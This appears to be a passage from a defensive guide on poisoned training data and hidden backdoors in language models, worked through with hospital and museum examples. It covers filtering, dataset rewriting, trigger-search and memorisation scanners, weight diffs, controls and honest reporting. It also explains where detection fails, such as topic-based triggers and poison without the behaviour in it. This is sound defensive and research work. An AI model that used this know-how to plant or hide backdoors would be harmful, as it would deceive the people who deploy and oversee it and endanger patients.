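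The simplest form of deduplication computes a hash of every document and keeps one document per hash, which takes little computing even for a billion pages. It would reduce 250 copies of one poisoned page to a single page. It misses copies with small changes, such as the ransomware samples. To find those, a team has to compare overlapping phrases or group documents by similarity, which takes more computing and judgement. Discharge letters written from one template are near-duplicates, so a strict setting could delete thousands of genuine letters. The hospital should strip out the template before comparing the letters.

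Deduplication also interferes with the consensus method, because it deletes the copies that the method counts. A developer who uses both has to count the copies before deduplicating.

### Outlier tests and classifiers

An outlier test looks for examples that differ from the rest. The usual method turns each document into a list of numbers, as a retrieval model does, and flags documents whose numbers are far from the others or form a small separate cluster. Some versions take the numbers from inside a model already trained on the suspect data. These require training once to find the poison and again without it, which is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining.

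NIST reports that these tests have worked well on image classifiers and work better when poison makes up a large share of the data. That is a serious limitation, because a few hundred documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor. Among a billion web pages, 250 poisoned ones are hard to distinguish from the millions of harmless pages that also look unusual, such as parts lists and chess notation. In the hospital's data, the most unusual letters may be those about the rarest diseases, and deleting them would make the assistant worse for patients with those diseases.

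A classifier detects particular kinds of content, such as hate speech, gibberish or answers to harmful requests. It can find poison that removes a model's refusals if the poisoned examples contain openly harmful answers. It won't find an example that recommends one company's product in polite English unless someone has trained it to. Small classifiers use little enough compute to run on web-scale data. A large language model that reads each document can recognise more, but it uses far more compute per document.

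NIST also cites a theoretical result that applies to both methods. Without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if all the questions about marigolds in the museum's fine-tuning data have German answers, someone has to ask the museum whether that is a prank or a policy for a visiting German exhibition, because the data alone can't show which.

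### What a filter's catch rate means

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones.

| | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 999,999,750 | About 1,000,000 | About 999,000,000 |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 247 or 248 | 2 or 3 |

This filter removes poison very well. The developer loses a thousandth of the data, and two or three poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

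As an alarm, it is useless. Only about one in 4,000 of the removed documents contains poison:

248 ÷ (1,000,000 + 248) ≈ 0.025%

The developer may have stopped an attack without learning that there was one. One person would need more than eight working years to read all the removed documents at one minute each. The total number removed wouldn't reveal the attack either. If the false alarms are independent, their number will vary by about 1,000 between comparable datasets, so an extra 248 removals would go unnoticed.

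The same filter works well for the hospital. If 50 of the hospital's 20,000 examples are poisoned, the filter will flag about 50 poisoned examples and 20 clean ones, and a nurse could read all 70 in an afternoon. Most of the flagged examples would be poisoned because poison is 10,000 times more common in this dataset.

#### Raising the attacker's costs

A filter that catches a fixed share of poison forces the attacker to place more of it. If *c* is the share caught and the attacker needs *k* documents to survive, the number to place is:

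documents to place = *k* ÷ (1 − *c*)

| Share of poison caught | Documents to place for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

Each improvement in a filter's catch rate matters more than the last. Going from 90% to 99% means an attacker must submit ten times as much to get the same amount through. That could be enough to stop someone who plants poisoned data by posting comments. Graf and colleagues estimated that getting 250 comments past existing filters would take between 100,000 and a million attempts. Adding a filter that caught 99% of what remained would raise that to between 10 million and 100 million, and site owners would probably notice.

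Two filters that each catch 90% of poisoned documents would together catch 99% if their mistakes were unrelated. But filters that rely on the same warning signs tend to miss the same documents, so a second one may add very little.

#### When the calculation fails

A 99% catch rate comes from testing the filter on known poison. If the filter can't distinguish new poison from clean text, it will flag both at the same rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it will probably remove none of the 250 poisoned documents, so the attacker doesn't have to add more. To catch 99% of that poison, the developer would have to discard 99% of all the data.

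The calculation also treats each document as a separate trial, but if an attacker writes all 250 to the same pattern, the filter will probably catch either all of them or none. If the filter has a 1% chance of missing the pattern, an average of 2.5 documents still survive, but the whole attack now has a 1% chance of getting through. With separate trials, that chance would be practically zero. Developers should therefore check how a filter performs on kinds of poison it has never seen, because its average performance on familiar kinds can hide a complete failure on a new one.

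#### A guarantee without recognising poison

Some defences limit how much any one document can affect the result. NIST describes methods that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and combine the models' answers. If each document goes into only one part, 250 poisoned documents can affect at most 250 models. With 501 models and a majority vote, clean models would still outnumber poisoned ones, however well the attacker had hidden the poison.

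The guarantee is strict only if the clean models agree on the answer. The method also takes a lot of compute. Training a small classifier 501 times might be worthwhile, but a language model trained on one five-hundredth of the data would perform poorly, and free-form answers are hard to put to a vote.

### Reading a sample by hand

People can notice things that nobody thought to program into a filter, but they can read only a small part of a large dataset. If a reviewer reads a random share *s* of the data and recognises poison with probability *r* when she sees it, her chance of missing all *k* poisoned examples is about:

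(1 − *s* × *r*)^*k*

For 50 poisoned examples among the hospital's 20,000, this gives:

| Examples read | Chance of missing all 50, if she recognises every one | If she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 61% | 78% |
| 1,000 (5%) | 8% | 28% |
| 2,000 (10%) | 0.5% | 8% |

Reading 2,000 examples at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on an assistant that will handle patient letters, especially since the reviewer will also find ordinary mistakes. She needs to find only one poisoned example if she can then use the provenance record to trace the rest. She should know to look for signs such as the same odd phrase in several examples or an answer that doesn't follow from its question.

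Reading documents at random is very unlikely to find rare poison in pretraining data. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a team that read 10,000 at random would have a 0.25% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Reviewers would do better to read documents from new or suspicious sources and to check samples of what the filters removed and kept.

### Rewriting every example

A team can also rewrite every example, without deciding which ones are bad. Halloran and Bhatt propose having a language model rewrite the whole dataset before fine-tuning. For each example, a search finds the three most similar examples in a trusted collection. The rewriting model receives these as samples of safe wording, along with instructions to remove any malicious content from the original example. The team then trains on the rewritten version. If the rewriting removes the trigger or the harmful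 content, the fine-tuned model can't learn a backdoor from that example.

They tested this on the same five backdoors and four models they used for CROW and CleanGen. The table gives the average attack success rate across the five backdoors. The middle column covers three simpler rewriting methods that don't use a trusted collection.

| Model | No defence | Simpler rewriting | Rewriting with trusted examples |
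|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 76.5% | 45.9–53.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 69.1% | 34.7–37.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 68.7% | 28.4–29.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 84.2% | 47.0–54.4% | 44.6% |
| Average | 74.6% | 40.2–42.9% | 30.7% |

Rewriting more than halved the success rate on average, but a backdoor that works 31% of the time is still a serious fault. Some of the remaining successes may be harmless, because Halloran and Bhatt counted any answer to a triggered request as a success for the attacker unless the model refused.

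Their datasets were also unusual, with 800 examples each, half of them poisoned. If the number of surviving poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor works, rewriting might do better against an attacker who placed only 50. On the other hand, the backdoors came from earlier research and were not designed to survive rewriting.

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that trusted examples help. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

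odds of a benign rewrite, with examples = odds without examples × *L*

Here *L* is how many times more likely the trusted examples are in a benign context than in a malicious one. The proof assumes that *L* is greater than 1 because the examples come from a benign collection, so the odds must rise. It doesn't give the size of *L*, so only the experiments can show whether the improvement is large or negligible.

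Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. When 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful, the four fine-tuned models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. With rewriting, they complied with 26% to 35%. But the two Llama models had complied with fewer than 3% before fine-tuning, so rewriting prevented only part of the damage to their refusals. Paraphrasing without any instruction about safety did not protect those two models.

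#### What rewriting costs

Rewriting the 800 examples took 1.13 minutes on one graphics processor and raised the total running time by 38.5%. At that speed, rewriting the hospital's 20,000 examples would take about half an hour. It would probably take longer, because letters are longer than the short texts in the test.

To measure any loss in usefulness, Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned each model on an ordinary instruction dataset and on a rewritten copy. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points for the others. The largest fall on any single benchmark was 1.2 points.

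These benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so they wouldn't reveal that a rewriting model had changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a discharge letter, or removed a warning because it mentioned an overdose. The hospital should automatically compare every number and drug name before and after rewriting, and have a doctor read a sample of the changes. It should also check where the rewriting model came from, since a poisoned one could poison every example. Another weakness of web-scale rewriting is that most of the plainly worded claims in the test by Graf and colleagues survived it.

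### Poison that doesn't contain the behaviour

All the checks on content work only if the poisoned text contains something a reviewer could find, such as questions about marigolds with German answers in the museum's data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a response to a prompt even when that pairing appears nowhere in its training data.

This is possible because each passage a model trains on shifts its parameters slightly, and two passages that look unrelated can shift them in similar directions. Training on one can then teach the model part of what the other would have taught. With enough passages of the right kind, a model can learn something that none of them states.

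Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a random secret response, and adds passages that teach the connection indirectly. Later, the owner gives the prompt to a suspect model and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 likeliest predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never seen the dataset would pass by luck for any one token with probability:

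20 ÷ 49,136 ≈ 0.04%

For a five-token response, the chance of passing on every token is about 1 in 10^17. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the combined evidence from four secrets had a probability below 10^−55 of occurring by chance. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, or at most 500,000 of the 10 billion used for that model. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not change significantly.

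A defender who searches the dataset for the secret response paired with its prompt will therefore find nothing. Blocking the model from repeating its training text word for word won't help either, because the response isn't copied from that text.

Other checks would have worked well against these passages, which looked like scrambled text. An existing quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality, and deduplication would have removed some of the poison because Bouaziz and colleagues repeated each passage. They don't report how much clean text the classifier would have rejected, so it's unclear whether using it would be practical. They also assumed that the dataset owner knew the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, and they didn't test whether the secrets survive post-training.

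*Winter Soldier* shows that poisoned data can contain no examples of the unwanted behaviour and still look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can also survive a wide range of data-level defences, even when the defender knows how the attack works. They recommend also auditing the trained model.

### What guidance and law ask for

Most official advice on poisoning is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guide, but doesn't oblige them to follow it. The guide's advice on records, hashes and signatures is specific enough to put into a contract. The agencies say they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering, which they call "a best-effort endeavor".

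The agencies also recommend that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this certificate without having looked for unknown poison. Asking the supplier how it filtered the data and what evidence it has that the filter worked, which the agencies also suggest, is more useful.

Two pieces of advice from NSA, CISA and FBI fit crude poisoning better than backdoors. The first is to add more clean data, so that it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The agencies limit this to cases with few poisoned examples, but extra clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The second is to suspect an attack if a model's performance changes abruptly, and natural drift if it changes slowly, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change.

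NIST likewise describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. It recommends checking downloads against published hashes and filtering the data, but warns that poison in a large corpus may be very hard to detect. The security organisation OWASP, whose lists of common software weaknesses many companies use as checklists, includes poisoning in its 2025 list for language models. The entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, is separate from the one on supply chains, so a company that works through the list has to consider both.

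The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their training, validation and test data properly, which includes considering how they collected the data and where it came from, and to keep it as free of errors as possible. Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but Article 15 requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. Neither article specifies a test that a provider must run or a share of poisoned data that a filter must catch.

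These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

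A hospital in the EU would have to work out which of its systems are high-risk. An assistant that only drafts letters may not be high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first is on the Act's list. If the hospital builds such a system for its own use, it counts as the provider and has to meet the requirements of both articles itself.

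## Testing a finished model for hidden backdoors

Screening can miss poisoned data, and the hospital can't screen the pretraining data of the model it downloaded. It can still test the finished model, but which tests it can run depends on what it has access to.

| What the tester has | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| The model's answers, as text | Try many inputs and look for abnormal answers |
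| The answers, with the probabilities of likely tokens | Also search for an output that the model is unusually ready to produce |
| The weights (another name for the parameters) | Also reconstruct a trigger from memorised data, and read the model's internal activations |
| An earlier version of the model from before the suspect training | Compare the two versions' answers, activations or weights |
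| The training data | Look up suspicious phrases, and train a clean copy for comparison |

The hospital is well placed to test its own fine-tuning because it has the data it used and the model from before and after. It has only the weights to work with when it tests the downloaded model. A clinic that uses an assistant through a website may have only the assistant's answers.

### Searching for inputs that cause abnormal behaviour

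The most direct test is to decide which behaviour would be a problem, add a candidate string to many prompts, and measure how often the behaviour appears. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to find out how well such searches work. They started from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and gave the backdoors four goals:

- answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse
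- labelling harmful requests as safe, in a model used as a safety classifier
- answering ordinary questions in a strongly negative tone
- writing negatively about one named person whenever that person comes up

The triggers included a single word, a short phrase, various names for one politician, and a style of writing. For the fourth goal, the person was the trigger. Poison made up between 1% and 10% of the training data, usually 10%. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison.

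The defender in *ToxScreen* has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or an earlier version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. A defence scores only if it recovers the planted trigger, not just some other string that makes the model misbehave.

Hughes and colleagues had good results with a simple method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, goal and trigger, and in the top three in 17. A trigger with no effect would rank first about once in 24,000 tries.

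Three more sophisticated searches never recovered the trigger. They built strings step by step using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. The strings they found were jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

The researchers made the look-up easier by putting the trigger on the list and inserting it where the model had learned to expect it. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger will find it only if it is on the list. A list can realistically cover single common tokens, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases, and testing each of those on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion answers.

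#### False hits and failures

The look-up also produced many false hits. In one Llama model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the planted trigger ranked first and worked 97% of the time, but half of the other candidates worked at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking there is uninformative. In other cases the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th. No search can recover a trigger that has no effect, and some of the backdoors barely worked. Even the most effective negative-tone backdoor took effect in only 5% of triggered answers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest.

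To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the models. Let *B* be the strength of a model's internal refusal signal, θ its parameters and *x* the input. They calculated:

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

This matrix shows how a change in the input alters the parameters' influence on refusal. Its largest stretching factor, σ₁, is high when the model is refusing normally. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. The score for a candidate is:

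ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. Keeping only candidates that had a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks but almost no planted triggers. However, the published plot shows the planted triggers only as one average per model size, and the method's description gives a cut-off of 0.70 rather than 0.80. The threshold therefore needs testing on new models.

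Backdoors with a broad trigger were easier to set off but harder to identify exactly. A Llama model trained to respond to names for one US president also responded to the names of two others, up to 97% of the time. A tester would learn that the trigger involved presidents, but not which one the attacker chose.

*ToxScreen* also suggests that ordinary benchmarks may help reveal backdoors. Average scores stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models', but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor against refusals and rose in those with the two kinds of negative slant. But noticing such a shift requires a matching clean model, which the defender in *ToxScreen* doesn't have.

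#### When only the answers are available

A tester without access to a model's weights can look for backdoors by feeding the model's output back in as input. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, asked a model an ordinary question, used its answer as the next question, and repeated this up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data, and eventually towards a trigger. They tried 20 starting questions on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters.

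The chains set off a backdoor in five of the six models. Only 23 of the 120 chains did so (19.2%), but a tester needs only one per model. If every chain had the same independent chance, 20 chains would almost always be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.192)^20 ≈ 98.6%

The real chances of detection varied widely, from 10 chains out of 20 in a Qwen model to none in a Gemma model, so more chains might never have exposed the sixth backdoor. Running more chains also makes a false alarm more likely. Two of the 120 chains on the original, clean models raised false alarms, and at that rate 20 chains would wrongly flag a clean model 29% of the time. Both false alarms came from the same Llama model, when the text turned to security cameras and an invented surveillance state. The backdoored version of that model had only one correct detection.

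The test was also easy because backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so drifting towards that data usually meant drifting towards the backdoor. The clean models had no fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how often the method would flag an innocently fine-tuned model.

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. The BAIT method starts from each token in the vocabulary and extends it with tokens that have a high probability across many harmless prompts. Hasan and Hossain cite an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, which means that a randomly chosen backdoored model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. Another method, ICLScan, needs only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what kind of output the attacker wants.

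### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised data

Memorisation endangers patients' records, but it can also give away an attacker. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. Their scanner uses this to look for a trigger without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, and needs only the weights:

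1. Give the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message, and let it continue. Do this under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often contains whole training examples.
2. Group similar outputs, keep fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and score the model's response.
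4. Compare the model's answers with and without the best candidates.

The scoring in the third step combines three signs. One uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

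*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If four next tokens are equally likely, *H* is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, *H* is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces the same reply causes a large drop like this, while one that makes a model write insecure code causes a smaller drop. The third sign is that the output with the candidate differs from the output without it.

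*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to produce a fixed output. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner outperformed BAIT and ICLScan.

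A reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words, and the original trigger in other positions, could also set off the backdoors it studied. This makes detection easier, but it also means the hospital can't make a model safe by blocking only the string it has found.

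#### Where reconstruction failed

Sun and colleagues ran the published scanner on models of their own. It flagged two of four models with a fixed trigger. In those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models in which a whole task, such as writing verse, activated the poison. Those 18 had a median score of 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. This is expected, because they have no trigger string for the scanner to reconstruct. But the leaked text of all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, so a person reading it might have noticed something that the score did not reflect.

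*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorisation on a backdoor with a broad trigger, an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the franchise. The paper's own scoring method ranked that text second, behind a meaningless number, but the text pointed only to the trigger's subject and would not have set off the backdoor. This was only a partial test of the scanner, because it used short texts and one setting instead of 510.

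### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes an input. A tester can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the activations that accompany a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an AUC above 99% for probes on deliberately backdoored models, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. But a probe detects a backdoor only when it is active, so it will miss one if none of the tester's prompts contains the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for checking live inputs than for certifying that a model has no backdoor.

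*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied the inner workings of 1- and 8-billion-parameter models with a backdoor that, much like the museum's, switches English text to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate, more interpretable features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. A tester who finds a suspicious feature should therefore check how removing it affects the model's behaviour.

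Working backwards from a known behaviour to an unknown trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement about the current year. They looked for internal changes that would produce the behaviour, then compared these with known features to work out what the trigger might be about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

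### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the tester has the model from before the suspect training, they can narrow the search to what the training changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on the same five backdoors, all in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Two of the backdoors made the model bring up whales.

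Their best method compares the weights. At each layer, it subtracts the earlier version's matrix from the suspect's and splits the difference into simpler parts:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(earlier) = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each *v*ᵢ is a pattern inside the layer, *u*ᵢ is what the changed model adds to its internal state when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the few *u*ᵢ with the largest σᵢ, estimates how the later layers would transform them, and lists the tokens that each would make more likely. For a whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

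This method put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, so they describe this score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. A tester who didn't know the word would get 16 lists of tokens per layer and have to decide which words were suspicious. In a model that writes a hospital's letters, "whale" would stand out, but the name of a drug would not.

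Testers can also compare the two versions' outputs, which doesn't require access to the weights. Diff Mining runs both versions on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts which tokens the suspect version most often gives a higher probability than the other version does. It did as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. But an attacker who anticipates a particular kind of comparison can defeat it, and no method withstood every evasion the researchers tried.

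Any comparison can find only what changed between the two versions. If the model the hospital downloaded already had a backdoor, the fine-tuned version probably has it too, and the comparison would not reveal it.

#### Comparing versions task by task

Sun and colleagues' method for finding poisoned tasks also compares two versions of a model, and the hospital could use it in its release test. They gave it 141 tasks, and it searched the three whose predictions had changed most for new recurring phrases.

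| Result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
| Target task in the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Target task correctly reported | 56 | 61 |

These rates look low partly because many of the attacks barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, the method reported the right task for 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models, a Qwen model that had picked up the phrase "make sure" from ordinary training on summaries. Without the comparison with the earlier version, the search for recurring phrases would have flagged 96 of 430 clean cases instead of none.

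When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. Rewording the test prompts also reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it weakened the attacks. Two measures based on the models' internal states put the right task in the top three for only 25 and 29 models, compared with 73 for the token probabilities.

### What an alarm means

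Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site is poisoned, and a test detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct because, as with the filter on a billion web pages, clean cases vastly outnumber poisoned ones.

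Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on what share of the models in a study are poisoned. Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92%, but half of their models were backdoored. Their method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. If those rates held on a site where one model in 1,000 is poisoned, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

Nobody knows what share of models are poisoned, and it probably differs between a well-known developer's release and an anonymous upload. The table shows how much this share matters, using the same test as before.

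| Share of models poisoned | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | Chance that a passed model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

A second test can make an alarm much more convincing. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of poisoning by 18 (90% ÷ 5%). If the chance of poisoning starts at one in 1,000, alarms from two unrelated tests with these rates would raise it to 24%, and alarms from three would raise it to 85%. But running the same test again adds little, and two tests that both react to heavy fine-tuning will flag many of the same clean models.

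If a scanner proposes a trigger, the tester should try to confirm it, for instance by adding it to a few hundred new prompts and checking whether the behaviour appears. The tester should also try random strings of the same length, because *ToxScreen* showed that many strings can break a weak model's refusals. If the proposed trigger works far more often than the random strings and has no effect on the earlier version of the model, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than any scanner score.

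### Planted backdoors as controls

A test that finds no backdoor is informative only if it would have found one had it been there. To check this, the hospital can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of its model, run the whole test on that copy, and then delete the copy. The person running the test should not know which copies contain backdoors. If the test misses a planted backdoor, then finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

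Testing one copy is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Even with 20 copies, if the test finds the backdoor in 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

The hospital also needs clean copies of the model with the same fine-tuning, to measure false alarms. The most useful clean copy is trained on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for every backdoor and found that two of their apparent detections were false. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top of its list, but ranked it just as high in the control, where the trigger did nothing. The method had only detected that the phrase was in the training data.

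A test that finds backdoors planted by testers may miss those planted by an attacker. Testers tend to use short, fixed strings as triggers, and some tests work only on those. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors activated by who is speaking, and cites others activated by fine-tuning the model or by pieces of text spread over a conversation. A list of candidate words would not include any of these triggers. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than the ones they tested.

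The planted behaviour also affects how easy a backdoor is to detect. The trigger-reconstruction scanner relies on predictable output, and a fixed reply makes the output far more predictable. A backdoor that slightly changes a dose would produce a much weaker signal. The hospital should plant several kinds of backdoor, including one that a topic activates and one that affects the content of letters, and report the detection rate for each separately. A combined rate could look good just because most of the planted backdoors were easy to find.

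### A test sequence for the hospital

The hospital can begin with the cheap tests and use their results to direct the expensive ones.

1. **Check the files.** Confirm that the downloaded weights match the developer's checksum, and scan them for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning a first line of defence, but it won't find a backdoor in the weights.
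2. **Decide what to look for.** Write down the behaviours that would matter, such as lost refusals, leaked letters or wrong doses, and what result would count as an alarm. Doing this first prevents the team from explaining away a bad result later.
3. **Run the ordinary tests.** Compare refusals, letter quality and truthfulness before and after fine-tuning. Some backdoors show up even without the trigger. The strongest refusal backdoor in *ToxScreen*'s 12-billion-parameter model let through 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent.
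4. **Compare the two versions.** Use real tasks from every department, because the comparison can miss a task that isn't on the list. Have a doctor read the words and phrases that have become more common.
5. **Run a trigger-reconstruction scanner on both versions.** This is the only step here that searches the downloaded model itself for an unknown trigger. Read the leaked text as well as the score, and keep it confidential, since it may contain patients' details.
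6. **Try candidate triggers.** Start with unusual phrases that recur in the fine-tuning data, then add common medical terms and random tokens. Measure each of the behaviours from the second step.
7. **Repeat steps 3 to 6 on the control copies**, both planted and clean.
8. **Follow up every alarm.** Try the suspected trigger on new prompts and on the earlier version, then search the training data for it. If it appears there, the provenance record will show who supplied it.

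If the scanner flags only the fine-tuned version, the hospital should suspect its own data. If it flags both the fine-tuned version and the downloaded model, the problem may be in the downloaded model, or the scanner may be reacting to something harmless in that family of models. Scanning an unrelated model of similar size would at least show whether such scores are common. Scanning another organisation's fine-tuned version wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations, because that version would share the same base.

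### Wording a negative result

Even if the tests find nothing, the hospital can't report that the model is free of backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable. The hospital also shouldn't say that the model is "99.99% likely to be clean". That figure, from the alarm table, depends on the example's assumption that one model in 1,000 is poisoned.

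What the hospital can report is what it tested, how well the tests worked on the controls, and what they did not cover. With invented results, the statement might read:

The hospital tested version 3 of its letter-writing assistant in May and found no evidence of a backdoor. The same tests detected 18 of 20 planted backdoors activated by a fixed phrase and 3 of 10 activated by a topic, and raised a false alarm on 1 of 20 clean copies. These results apply only to version 3. The tests covered refusals, patient details and drug doses in 40 kinds of task, but not triggers spread over several messages. The hospital tested the downloaded model less thoroughly than its own fine-tuning because it had no earlier version of that model and no access to its pretraining data.

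A manager who reads this can see that the tests are fairly good at finding fixed phrases and poor at finding topics. Without the 3 out of 10 result, which might look embarrassing, she could easily assume that the tests were equally good at both. The last sentence matters because any further fine-tuning can introduce a new backdoor, even if the hospital uses the same supplier and the same kind of data.

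## Containing and repairing a model that may be poisoned

The hospital's tests missed 7 of the 10 planted backdoors that were triggered by a topic, so the hospital should run its assistant as if a similar backdoor had got through. The most dependable controls run in ordinary software outside the model. A firewall can block a connection whatever the model writes, while a poisoned model may ignore an instruction such as "never send patient data" because the instruction is only part of its input.

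### Controls that hold even if the model is poisoned

Exfiltration requires access to private data, activation of the backdoor and delivery to the attacker. Most of these controls interrupt access or delivery:

| Control | What it interrupts | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Give the assistant only the data its task needs | Access | The data its task does need |
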